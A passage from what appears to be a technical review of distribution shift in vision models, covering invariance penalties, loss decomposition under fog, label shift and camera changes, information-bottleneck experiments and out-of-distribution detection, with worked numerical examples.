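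IRM was 10 points behind the oracle with 500 images and 2 points behind with 2,000. The oracle gained 11 points, so part of IRM's improvement came from recognising digits better. IRM beat ordinary training by 3 points with 500 images and by 1 point with 2,000, but results with 500 images varied by more than 2 points between runs. These accuracies can't be compared with those on the original coloured MNIST, where flipped labels limit a shape-only classifier to 75%.

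Ordinary training also benefited from diversity. With 2,000 images, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased accuracy on the worst group of images from 61% to 84% for IRM, and from 54% to 76% for ordinary training. IRM already led by 7 points at γ = 0, where the environments do not reveal the shortcut, so some of its advantage may be a general regularising effect.

### When the data suffice but the search is too slow

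Even when there is enough data to determine the stable features, there may be no fast way to compute them. Zhou and colleagues prove a conditional version of this. They start with a prediction problem in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few of the many inputs. They then copy the problem into several environments and add one shortcut feature, a number equal to the label times an environment-specific factor, plus noise.

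An exhaustive search finds the hidden combination from a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially with the problem's size. Any algorithm whose running time grew only as a fixed power of that size would also solve the original problem that quickly, which the proof assumes is impossible.

The result depends entirely on that assumption. A well-known conjecture about finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network makes it plausible, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from that conjecture. They also show that a simpler version of the prediction problem is easy, because each input's correlation with the label reveals the hidden combination. The difficulty comes from finding the predictive combination, which would be just as hard with one environment and no shortcut. The theorem therefore shows that removing shortcuts can be hard because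 ordinary learning can be hard, and we can infer little from it about typical images. Zhou and colleagues present it as a worst case and list structures that make fast methods work, such as shortcuts whose correlation with the label visibly varies.

### Penalties that remove a shortcut and penalties that shrink it

With suitable environments, a developer still has to choose a penalty and its strength λ. In the small model of Wang and colleagues, where the weight on a feature is a product wθ, the reason why some penalties remove a shortcut and others only shrink it lies in the training objective near zero. For very small $w$ and $\theta$, the objective with a penalty on w² is approximately

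$$-a\,w\theta+\tfrac12(\mu+\lambda\gamma)\,w^2+\tfrac12\mu\,\theta^2.$$

The first term is the gain from using the feature. As before, $a$ is the strength of its signal, μ is weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero, and γ is the feature's sensitivity to the environment, not the separation parameter of Zhou and colleagues. For a given w, the best θ is aw/μ, and substituting it leaves

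$$\tfrac12\left(\mu+\lambda\gamma-\frac{a^2}{\mu}\right)w^2.$$

If the bracket is negative, increasing w lowers the objective and the model learns the feature. If it is positive, w returns to zero. The feature therefore vanishes at

$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}.$$

By contrast, a penalty on the square of the product, (wθ)², only limits how much of the feature the model learns. When both parameters are 0.01, the gain term is on the order of 0.0001 and the penalty is on the order of 0.00000001. Near zero, the gain is always larger than the penalty, so the model always learns some of the feature.

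Suppose μ is 0.1, a shortcut has signal 0.5 and sensitivity 1, and a stable feature has signal 0.4 and sensitivity 0.1. The shortcut's weight reaches zero at λ = 2.4, and the stable feature's weight reaches zero at λ = 15. The table shows the final weights, with the curvature of the prediction loss set to 1.

| λ | Penalty on w²: shortcut | Penalty on w²: stable | Penalty on (wθ)²: shortcut | Penalty on (wθ)²: stable |
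|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Any λ from 2.4 to just below 15 removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature, but reduces its weight. The lower end of this range is the best choice here.

If the stable feature is too sensitive to the environment, every penalty strong enough to remove the shortcut also removes the stable feature. With a sensitivity of 0.75, for example, the stable feature would vanish at λ = 2, before the shortcut does. This can happen even when the feature's label rule is perfectly stable. For a penalty that matches average codes, sensitivity means how much the feature's average varies between environments. The wheels in the earlier example have a high sensitivity because they are visible much less often on a quiet night.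 A weak signal can cause the same failure. At sensitivity 0.1, the stable feature needs a signal above about 0.18 to survive a penalty that removes the shortcut.

The penalty can remove the shortcut at a finite strength only if there is weight decay. Without it, the network can lower the penalty by making w smaller and θ larger, which leaves their product unchanged. Reducing the weight decay μ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the required strength from 2.4 to 25.

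IRMv1 also penalizes the product, but its penalty can rise as the outputs shrink. In the earlier regression example, the brightness feature with outputs of ±0.7 had an average squared slope of 0.0196. Halving the outputs to ±0.35 raises it to 0.065, and it falls below its starting value only when the outputs are close to zero. Training that reduces the outputs gradually therefore has to pass through higher penalties, and it may stop at the shortcut. Wang and colleagues, whose expansion contains the terms that produce this rise, predict irregular paths with sudden drops as λ grows.

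Wang and colleagues found the same division between removal and shrinkage in ReLU networks, but at different strengths than in the small model.

Stable information may also lie in a combination of features that are individually unstable. At dusk, a car and the road both get darker, but the contrast between them may stay the same. Wang and colleagues tested a pair of features whose shifts cancel in a similar way, alongside a separate shortcut. Penalties that treated each feature separately suppressed the shortcut but also destroyed the useful pair. Penalties that accounted for the joint shifts preserved the pair, but they used the true sensitivities from the simulation. A finite number of training environments does not determine those sensitivities without further assumptions, and the standard methods did not reliably keep the pair while removing the shortcut.

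## Which shifts change the task-relevant content itself?

In the failures described so far, the image still contains a stable feature that a better method could find. Other shifts remove that feature or change its relation to the label, so no choice of penalty will help. An error analysis by Federici and colleagues separates the two cases.

### Where the loss comes from

Suppose a developer measures a classifier's log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the correct label, averaged over the test data. If the encoder is noiseless, this loss has three parts:

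$$\underbrace{H(Y|X)}_{\text{missing from the image}}+\underbrace{I(X;Y|Z)}_{\text{lost by the encoder}}+\underbrace{D_{KL}\big[p(y|z)\,\|\,q(y|z)\big]}_{\text{classifier mismatch}}$$

All three parts of the loss refer to the test condition. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains even with the whole image, so no model can have a lower loss. I(X;Y|Z) is the label information that the image contains and the code doesn't. The third part is the mismatch between the true label probabilities for a code, p(y|z), and the classifier's output, q(y|z). Federici and colleagues define the test error as the loss above H(Y|X) and prove that the sum of the other two parts is an upper bound on it when the encoder is noisy.

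In the earlier brightness example, 90% of dark crops contain a car by day and 10% do at night. In both conditions, half of all crops contain a car, and the image also shows whether it is night. The table gives the nighttime loss in bits for classifiers trained on daytime crops.

| Code | Missing from the image | Lost by the encoder | Mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
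| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Brightness, reversed at night | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Discarding brightness loses 0.5 bits but avoids a 2.5-bit penalty, so even a constant code does better than the shortcut. The third code is better still, but an encoder can compute it only if its training or design reflects the reversal at night.

Now suppose the crops are too small to show the time of day. The same crop then has different label probabilities in the two conditions, which is concept shift, and no encoder can repair it. Federici and colleagues prove that

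$$\text{training error}+\text{test error}\;\geq\;\frac{I(Y;t|X)}{1-\alpha},$$

where t again records whether an example belongs to the training or the test data, and α is the smaller of the two shares. With equal shares, the concept shift in the example is 0.53 bits and the errors add up to at least 1.06 bits. A classifier that always answers 50% reaches this floor exactly, with an error of 0.53 bits in each condition. One that fits the day perfectly has an error of 2.54 bits at night.

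Another result is that the mismatch is small if the classifier fits the training data and the label probabilities for each code differ little between training and test. Methods that enforce a stable label rule are meant to meet the second condition. The result applies only to codes that occur in both training and test data.

The information an encoder discards may add little error in training but much more in use. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* describes this asymmetry and notes that a developer cannot observe the resulting error. For example, if a compressed code drops tail lights on clear days, unlabelled foggy recordings would not reveal the omission.

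Shifts in driving images fall into roughly five kinds, which raise different parts of the loss.

| Shift | Example | Part of the loss that grows |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance changes | Colour cast, mild rain | Encoder loss or mismatch, both avoidable |
| Information is destroyed | Thick fog | Uncertainty left in the image |
| The mapping changes | New focal length | Mismatch |
| Label frequencies change | Fewer cars at night | Mismatch |
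| New content appears | Unseen object or pose | Mismatch, without a known limit |

### Appearance changes

Suppose a new camera multiplies all red values by 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 restores the original image, apart from rounding, so the tinted image contains practically as much information about the label as the original. Any loss of accuracy comes from the encoder and the classifier. Mild rain is similar if drops blur a few parts of a car and the rest is enough to recognise it.

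A colour cast caused by a change of camera is the most favourable case for invariance. A designer who expects such casts can add random tints to the training images and train the encoder to ignore them. Feature matching can also help if both cameras record similar scenes with similar label frequencies, although matching alone doesn't ensure that cars seen by one camera are encoded near cars seen by the other.

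Simulated data can differ from real data in the same harmless way. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) observe that earlier fog simulators gave the haze a blue or green tint. They base the neutral colour of their simulated fog on more than 2,000 photographs of real fog. A detector that ignores small tints should be able to learn from either kind of simulator.

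### Information that fog destroys

Fog mixes the light from an object with light that the droplets scatter into the camera. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) uses the standard optical model for this, in which a point with clear-weather brightness R at distance d appears with brightness

$$I=R\,t+L\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}.$$

L is the brightness of the fog, and β sets its density. For two neighbouring points at the same distance, t is the share of their contrast that remains after fog is added. The paper defines visibility as the distance at which t has fallen to 5%, which is about 3/β. The meteorological definition of fog requires visibility below 1 km, so β is at least 0.003 per metre.

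A fog density β of 0.03 per metre corresponds to a visibility of 100 metres. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) uses five densities from 0.005 to 0.06, including this one. The table uses this density for a car whose brightness in clear air differs from the road's by 40 of a camera's 256 levels.

| Distance | Contrast left | Difference in levels |
|---|---|---|
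| 25 m | 47% | 18.9 |
| 50 m | 22% | 8.9 |
| 100 m | 5% | 2.0 |
| 150 m | 1% | 0.4 |

Low contrast alone does not destroy information. If the camera recorded brightness exactly, software that knew L, β and the distances could subtract the fog's light and divide by t to recover the clear image. Real cameras add noise and round brightness to whole levels, and at 100 metres the division multiplies both the noise and the rounding error by 20.

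Fog can erase fine detail while leaving a car-sized patch measurable. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 levels, a single pixel at 100 metres leaves a 31% chance of confusing car and road. Averaging 100 pixels with independent noise makes a mistake very unlikely. Uneven fog weakens the advantage of a larger patch, because a thicker bank of fog can itself look like a faint patch. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* acknowledges that uniform fog is a strong assumption.

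Fano's inequality converts missing information into a minimum error rate. Once you know a yes/no guess, the only thing still uncertain about the label is whether the guess was wrong. The remaining uncertainty about the label therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong:

$$H(Y|X)\;\leq\;-P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P),$$

where P is the error rate. A balanced label has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the image contains half a bit about it, half a bit is missing, and P must be at least 11%. With only 0.1 bits left in the image, the minimum is 32%. This applies to every method, including one trained on unlimited labelled fog.

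The actual minimum may be higher than 11%. If fog hides half the crops completely and leaves the others clear, the images again contain half a bit about the label on average. But the best possible detector can only guess on the hidden crops, so it is wrong on 25% of all crops. A detector can reach 11% only if every crop leaves the same 11% chance of a mistake.

Invariance cannot lower these error rates, and matching features can make the predicted probabilities worse. If codes must have the same distribution in fog as on clear days, each hidden crop needs a code that also occurs on clear days, when the classifier was nearly certain. If the classifier assigns 99% to one of two answers on hidden crops but is right only half the time, its log loss on them is 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit if it had assigned 50% to each. The classifier needs information about the fog to be less confident on hidden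 crops, and this kind of training removes that information.

### The same pixels with another label

With a simple camera, an object of height H at distance d spans fH/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. A 1.5-metre-tall car that spans 50 pixels is 30 metres away if the focal length is 1,000 pixels and 37.5 metres away if it is 1,250. A distance estimator trained only with the first camera would place every such car 20% too close when used with the second, even if the image is sharp.

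Pooling data from both cameras doesn't solve this if the model's only input is the car's height in pixels. If both distances are equally likely for a 50-pixel car, the best single estimate is 33.75 metres, which is wrong by 3.75 metres each time. Dividing the pixel height by the focal length before estimating the distance removes the error. The estimator therefore needs camera information at least until it has made this division. An encoder that discards this information earlier introduces concept shift into a problem that had none.

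Whether feature matching learns to divide pixel height by focal length depends on how far away the cars are. If both cameras record cars at the same range of distances, the pixel heights from the second camera are 25% larger, and dividing by the focal length makes the two distributions match. If the second camera is instead used on faster roads, where all distances are 25% longer, the pixel heights already match, so feature matching does not require the division and the 20% error remains.

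A change in labelling rules, as with the pick-up trucks earlier, is harder to correct because the image may contain no sign of it. The model then needs the written rule or some new labels.

### Changed label frequencies

When cars become rarer but look the same, a classifier needs only a correction to its probabilities. Matching feature distributions turns this mild shift into a source of error. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error rates in the training environment S and the target T satisfy

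$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\geq\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2,$$

provided that the labels differ at least as much as the codes. The Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no values. Its square is the entropy of the two distributions' average minus the average of their entropies.

The proof uses two facts. A classifier's outputs cannot differ more between environments than the codes it receives. In each environment, the distance between the outputs and the true labels is at most the square root of the error rate. So if the labels differ a lot between two environments but the codes hardly differ, the error rate must be large in at least one of them.

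Suppose again that half the crops contain cars by day and a fifth do at night. The average frequency is 35%, which has an entropy of 0.934 bits. The day and night entropies are 1 and 0.722 bits, which average 0.861. The difference between 0.934 and 0.861 is 0.073, and its square root, 0.27, is the distance between the label distributions. If the codes have exactly the same distribution by day and at night, the day and night error rates add up to at least 0.073/2, or 3.7%.

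The earlier count for the same frequencies gave a much higher total error of 30%, and no classifier that uses matched features can do better. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound is not the tightest, but it is useful in practice because it also covers partial matching and shows how much the codes must differ between day and night. A code that equals the label has a distance of 0.27 between day and night, which is where the bound reaches zero.

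They also trained DANN on four transfers between collections of handwritten digits and house numbers with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the new collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept rising. The decline is consistent with the bound, but matching the wrong digits to each other would also lower accuracy.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* proposes matching codes only within each label, a condition called separation. If this holds, the training and target error rates add up to at most twice the highest error rate for any class in training. Because the target has no labels, the method first estimates how its label frequencies differ from those in training. It then uses that estimate to reweight the training codes and matches the target's codes to them.

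The method estimates the share of cars at night from the classifier's known error rates. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of cars and mistakes 10% of empty roads for cars. At night, it outputs "car" for 26% of crops. If a share c of the crops contain cars, then 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.26, so c is 20%. Since half the daytime crops contain cars, the method weights each daytime car by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each daytime empty road by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

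This way of calculating car frequency from the classifier's outputs works only if cars are as easy to recognise as before. If fog reduced the recognition rate to 60%, the classifier would output "car" for 20% of crops, and the same calculation would give a car frequency of 12.5%. That estimate would be too low because it counts missed cars as absent.

### New objects and poses

A detector may have no training images of an overturned lorry or a wheelchair in traffic. When such images appear at test time, they break support overlap, on which most of the classification guarantees depend. The image can contain everything a person needs to recognise the object, but the training data contains no evidence about the right output.

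Feature matching is risky when the shift introduces something new, such as an overturned lorry, because it encourages the encoder to give the lorry a code that already occurs in training, perhaps that of a bridge or an empty road. Training the encoder to ignore rotation helps with some poses. An overturned lorry may then get roughly the same code as an upright one, although its underside is still new. For a new class of object, the developer needs labels or a model that has already learned about the class from other data.

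Ruan and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness partly to captions, which tend to describe a photograph and a sketch of the same thing in similar words. Training on pairs of images and captions can therefore bring the representations of the photograph and the sketch together before any driving data are used. This helps only with things that the captions distinguish.

### Mixed shifts

Real fog combines several of these shifts. It fades colours, destroys distant detail and, as Mohamed and Huang note, usually coincides with fewer vehicles and pedestrians on the streets. A method designed for one shift may fail because of another, as the frequency estimate did above.

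It therefore helps to ask which parts of the data-generating process have changed. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which a label depends on ten binary causes and on hidden noise that flips it 20% of the time. A variable W reveals the noise almost perfectly in two training environments but is random in the target environment. Another variable, Z, copies the label 90% of the time and W otherwise. The table gives error rates.

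| Information used | Training 1 | Training 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Predicting the label only from its causes is safe but discards useful information such as Z. Z is an effect of the label and depends slightly on the unstable W, but it still predicts the label accurately because the process that produces Z doesn't change. Most visual features are also effects of the object, so their reliability depends on whether the weather or the camera changes how the object produces them.

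Even unlimited training data and a list of possible changes often do not determine the target error. In such cases, Jalaldoust and colleagues search for the highest error compatible with both. Their analysis needs a causal diagram, which is hard to draw for pixels, and it assumes that every combination of values is possible in every environment, which excludes new content.

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, train a classifier to handle changes in both the inputs and the label rule. They estimate a label rule from each training environment and assume that the target's rule is some mixture of them. They also allow the target inputs to differ slightly from the unlabelled target examples, since a small sample may not be typical. They then minimise the worst-case loss within these limits. In the brightness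 example, if any mixture of the day and night rules is possible, the safest output for a dark crop is 50%, which also reached the floor on the combined error.

Kim and colleagues report large gains over existing methods on digit datasets and on images with known shortcuts, especially when target images are scarce. The mixture assumption limits which shifts such a method can cover. If the training cameras have focal lengths of 1,000 and 1,250 pixels, a car that spans 50 pixels is 30 or 37.5 metres away. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, it is 45 metres away, and no mixture of the two learned rules gives that distance any probability.

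### How to tell the kinds apart

The most direct check is to have people label the shifted images. In *MUSES*, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 2,500 driving images, most taken in bad weather or at night, in two stages. In the first stage, the annotators saw only the image. In the second, they also saw enhanced versions of it, neighbouring frames, LiDAR data, event camera recordings (which register changes in brightness), and footage of a drive through the same place in clear weather. Labelling took an average of 4.6 hours per image.

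Annotators marked a region "unknown class" if they could not tell what it showed, which points to missing information. They marked it "other class" if they could tell what it showed, such as a wheelchair, but it belonged to none of the 19 classes. This label points to content outside the model's list of classes. Regions that they could label only in the second stage have a known correct label, but the annotators could not identify them from the single image.

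An image can still contain information that a person can't read from it. Enhancing an image cannot add information, so if an annotator recognises a car only in the enhanced version, the original already contained enough information to recognise it. A network might use a difference of two brightness levels that a person would overlook.

Another check is to train a detector on labelled data from the target condition. If it does as well in fog as another detector does on clear days, the foggy images contain the necessary information and the original detector failed to use it. A poor result is harder to interpret, because there may have been too little foggy data. Mohamed and Huang trained a detector on simulated fog and then on real fog, and it scored up to 1.2 mAP points higher than one trained only on real fog. This gain appeared only when the second stage used ten times the default learning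 rate. At the default rate, the detector did worse than the one trained only on real fog. A score from one training run is therefore a lower bound on how well a detector can do with those images.

Simulated fog allows a cleaner comparison because it leaves the objects and their labels unchanged. Suppose a clear-day detector loses 20 points on foggy copies of its test images, and training on foggy copies recovers 15. None of the drop can be due to changed label frequencies or new objects, and probably no more than the remaining 5 points are due to information lost to the fog. The result applies to real fog only as far as the simulation is realistic. In 440 pairwise comparisons, people preferred Mohamed and Huang's images to those of an established simulator 93% of the time, but that preference does not show that the images match real fog.

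A second sensor can serve as a reference if the shift affects it less. LiDAR works in the dark, so it can detect cars that a camera misses at night. It is less reliable in fog, because droplets weaken the laser pulse and reflect some of it back. Brödermann and colleagues show a scene in bad weather where the LiDAR data were too poor for 3D labelling, but annotators could still mark the distant cars in the camera image. Bad weather affects radar less, but the radar they used has a horizontal resolution of 0.9 degrees, or about 1.6 metres at a distance of 100 metres. That is nearly the width of a car, so the radar data can show that an object is there but not always what it is.

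LiDAR is especially useful for finding a changed mapping because it measures distance without using the camera's focal length. In the focal-length example, the camera's estimates would be 0.8 times the LiDAR distances for both near and far cars. A constant ratio suggests that the camera's geometry has changed, so correcting the focal length would be a better first step than training the encoder to ignore the camera.

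## Does compression alone make vision models more robust?

A developer who has only clear-day images can still use a bottleneck, but the earlier theorems give limited reason to expect it to help in fog. Experiments with larger networks have found gains on altered images, mostly of a few points or less, but it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from compression.

### Corrupted photographs

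In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) trained 86 networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the networks used the conditional bottleneck described earlier, with noise in the code during training but not at test time.

They tested the networks on two kinds of shift. ImageNet-C applies 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur and fog, at five strengths to the ordinary test images. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs that expose common weaknesses of ImageNet models, such as relying on texture. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained without data augmentation.

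| Test images | Ordinary training | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 71.3% | 65.4% |
| Frost | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Motion blur | 66.3% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 96.8% | 94.9% |

Some of the gain under shift probably reflects a better classifier in general, since the clean error also fell by 1.2 points. The gain on motion blur is barely larger than that. On Gaussian noise it is 5.9 points, which a better clean classifier is unlikely to explain. (The clean gain may itself be slightly inflated, because Fischer and Alemi chose the best of ten penalty strengths by clean test accuracy and had only one ordinary network to compare it with.)

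Data augmentation helped more. AutoAugment, which trains the network on randomly altered images, lowered the error of ordinary training from 71.3% to 59.8% on Gaussian noise and from 63.3% to 53.0% on fog. Adding the bottleneck to AutoAugment lowered the fog error by another 2 points, to 51.0%. On ImageNet-A, a deeper and wider network with AutoAugment had an error of 86.2% without the bottleneck and 83.7% with it.

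The bottleneck's most striking effect was on accuracy under adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to fool a particular network. For the deeper ResNet-152 without AutoAugment, this accuracy rose from under 1% to about 16%. Changes caused by fog or a new camera aren't designed to fool the network, so this result is only weak evidence about robustness to them.

### A bottleneck inside a multimodal model

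*Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh et al., 2025) applied the idea to multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. Its main model was LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the bottleneck sits after layer 24 of the 32 layers in the language model. As in the method of Alemi and colleagues, a small added network produces a noisy code, and a penalty pulls the code towards a fixed reference distribution. Here, each piece of the image or text gets its own code. The last eight layers then receive the average of the noisy code and the original representation.

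The bottleneck's placement and the averaging were both necessary. Training did not converge when the bottleneck was at layer 20 or earlier, or when the noisy code made up three quarters of the mixture instead of half.

The main test used 27 altered versions of a set of 90 image-question pairs. Nine versions changed only the image, by adding blur, fog, frost or noise or by adjusting brightness or contrast. Nine changed only the question, by adding typing errors, changing words or translating it into Arabic, Greek or Hindi. The other nine changed both. GPT-4o, another language model, rated the answers relative to reference answers, which would score 100.

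| Version | Ordinary tuning | Weight decay | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| Image altered | 73.4 | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| Question altered | 72.2 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| Both altered | 62.3 | 59.5 | 64.4 |

For perception, the row with altered images matters most, and there the bottleneck model scores 0.8 points higher than the ordinary one. Altering the images lowers the ordinary model's score by 4.4 points and the bottleneck model's by only 1.9. However, 1.7 points of that 2.5-point difference come from the bottleneck model's lower score on unaltered data. Differences this small are also uncertain, because the test has only 90 questions and another model judges the answers.

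A second test used 9,000 questions about whether particular objects were present in an image. The bottleneck raised accuracy from 84.1% to 85.0% on altered images and from 87.0% to 87.8% on unaltered ones. The drop caused by the alterations therefore hardly changed, going from 2.9 to 2.8 percentage points.

The other results are mixed but mostly favourable. The average score on four general multiple-choice benchmarks stayed at 50.9. On three collections of unusual questions from real users, a version that learns its reference distribution raised the scores from 51.6 to 54.6, from 156.9 to 168.8, and from 60.0 to 60.4. With Prism-7B, which has two image encoders, the bottleneck raised the score from 53.8 to 63.2 when both image and question were altered, but only from 75.3 to 76.2 when only the image was altered. Training took about a fifth longer, and answering took almost the same time.

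### Compression, noise or regularisation?

In both sets of experiments, the bottleneck both adds noise to the codes and uses a penalty to pull them towards a reference distribution. Noise alone might improve robustness, because a classifier trained on noisy codes can't rely on tiny differences between them. The penalty might also help as a general regulariser, for example by grouping the codes of each class more tightly.

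The noise and the penalty also affect each other. Suppose one number in the code has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its noiseless values follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. The number then carries

$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+s^2)$$

bits about the image, which is 0.5 bits for $s=1$ and 3.3 bits for $s=10$. Without a penalty, the network can increase $s$ until the noise hardly matters. The penalty makes that expensive. To find out what each part contributes, one would have to train four networks: with both, with only the noise, with only the penalty, and with neither.

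Fischer and Alemi compared ImageNet networks that had both a noisy code and a compression penalty with networks that had neither. They kept the weight decay and other training settings the same, so those can't explain the gains, but the noise could. Their closest approach to a noise control is a pair of networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Both had noisy codes, but the penalty had a weight of 1 in the first network and 0.007 in the second. On corrupted images, the first had an error score of 52.0 and the second 61.2, both measured relative to a reference network. This suggests that the strength of the penalty matters and that noise alone doesn't explain the result. The comparison doesn't show whether the same penalty would have worked equally well on a noiseless code.

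Fischer reports a similar comparison in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020), using CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set for the same ten classes. Strong compression gave 93.6% accuracy and weak compression 91.9%. The difference was smaller on the original test set, 97.5% against 97.1%. But more compression is not always better. In Fischer and Alemi's main series on CIFAR-10, every network with a penalty weight above 0.37 fell to chance accuracy, which they attribute to insufficient capacity.

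Oh and colleagues also tested weight decay, a common regulariser. It did worse than the bottleneck in all four rows of the table above, so the gains don't come from just any kind of regularisation. But none of their ablations keeps the noise and removes the penalty. That control is especially important in their design because the original code bypasses the bottleneck. If the penalty turned the noisy code into pure noise, the last layers would still receive the original code with noise added, and the penalty would not limit how much information got through.

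They also varied the share of the noisy code in the mixture, using the version with a learned reference distribution. On the object questions with altered images, accuracy rose steadily with the share, from 84.2% at one tenth to 84.9% at one half. On the altered text questions, the score was 73.1 at one tenth and 73.0 at one half. If compression caused both gains, one might expect the gain on the text questions to grow with the share too.

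### Weak features in a tight bottleneck

Loosening a bottleneck keeps weak but useful features that a tight one discards. It also lets in noise, so Ning and colleagues argue that no single penalty strength is right.

The exact objective would always drop pure noise, since noise adds no information about the label, but in a small training set noise can match the labels by chance. Suppose tail lights take 0.5 bits to store and add 0.02 bits about the label, while a pattern of sensor noise also takes 0.5 bits and appears to add 0.03. The bottleneck keeps the tail lights when β is below 0.04 and the noise when β is below 0.06, so any β that keeps the tail lights also keeps the noise.

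Their remedy uses two encoders, one for task features and one for noise. A discriminator receives pairs of codes, some from the same input and some shuffled between inputs. The encoders learn to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable, which makes the codes independent. The noise code must also help predict the label, because otherwise its encoder could achieve independence trivially by outputting random numbers. A second pair of encoders then searches the noise code for useful features that the first pair missed.

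Most of the evidence comes from tables of measurements. In one task, models learned to predict cement strength from 60 recipes, split between training and validation, and were tested on nine new ones. The ordinary bottleneck reached an R² of 0.62 and the separation method 0.90, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The advantage seems to depend on having little data. On a public concrete dataset with 30 training examples, separation scored 0.53 and the ordinary bottleneck 0.27. With 500 examples, the ordinary bottleneck scored 0.88 and separation 0.83, and a plain network did slightly better than either.

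Ning and colleagues' only image experiment used small subsets of CIFAR-10. With 1,000 training images, accuracy was 45.1% for ordinary training, 48.4% for the bottleneck and 51.9% for separation. They describe no shift between the training and test images, so their argument about robustness in vision is still largely untested.

### Inputs from outside the training environment

Compression might also remove the information that a system needs to recognise an unfamiliar input. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem about training in a single environment. The theorem assumes that an image consists of two independent parts, class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$. For colon tissue images, the domain features would be whatever shows that an image is a tissue scan and not, say, a street number.

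All the training images come from one domain, so the class features alone determine the training label. Yang and colleagues consider representations that are sufficient for the label and minimise

$$I(x_d,x_y;z)-\beta\, I(z;y).$$

Storing anything about $x_d$ increases the first term and adds nothing to the second. The optimal representation therefore satisfies $I(x_d;z)=0$.

The theorem doesn't determine what an encoder does with images unlike any in training, because the information is measured on the training distribution. If a domain feature is constant there, $I(x_d;z)$ is zero for every encoder, even one whose codes would change greatly if it were given an image of a street number.

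Yang and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence. They used 11 specialised datasets, including tissue scans, satellite images, food and playing cards. They trained on two thirds of the classes in each, then tested whether a detector could flag images from the remaining classes and images of entirely different kinds. The table gives average false-alarm rates, meaning the share of familiar images that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The averages exclude the rock dataset, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier. All three detectors use distances to the nearest training images in the code of the pre-trained vision model DINOv2.

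| Code | New classes, same kind of image | Different kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 after fine-tuning on the dataset | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| DINOv2 without fine-tuning | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Both, one after the other | 65.2% | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning improved detection of new classes but made it much harder to recognise images of a different kind, which should be easier. With a fine-tuned ResNet-50, a detector based on the classifier's confidence did even worse. On colon tissue, its false-alarm rate was 96.1% when the unfamiliar images were photographs of textures.

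The last row of the table shows the proposed fix, called domain filtering. A frozen copy of DINOv2 first measures how far an image is from its nearest neighbours in the training set, with a threshold that 99% of the training images pass. Images beyond the threshold count as unfamiliar, and the rest go to a second detector, which uses the fine-tuned code. The filter worked poorly on the rock dataset, where a few odd training images, such as a marble countertop, made the threshold too high. With a ResNet-50 as the second network, the false-alarm rate was still 52.5%, but it fell to 27.9% when the threshold let only 98% of the training images pass.

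Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure $I(x_d;z)$, and that a detector can fail even when the code contains the information it needs. The networks were trained with ordinary classification or a related contrastive loss, without a bottleneck penalty. The results therefore show that training on one narrow dataset can make unfamiliar images harder to detect, but not that adding a bottleneck makes this worse.

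### Features that are redundant in training

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, argue more generally for keeping extra features. They say that a set of features contains new information if adding it to the existing features lowers the error of the best linear classifier. Whether it does depends on the data. Suppose that on clear days, a car's shape alone gives an error of 2%, and adding tail lights leaves it at 2%. The tail lights then contain no new information. If in fog the error is 30% with shape alone and 10% with both, the tail lights do contain new information there.

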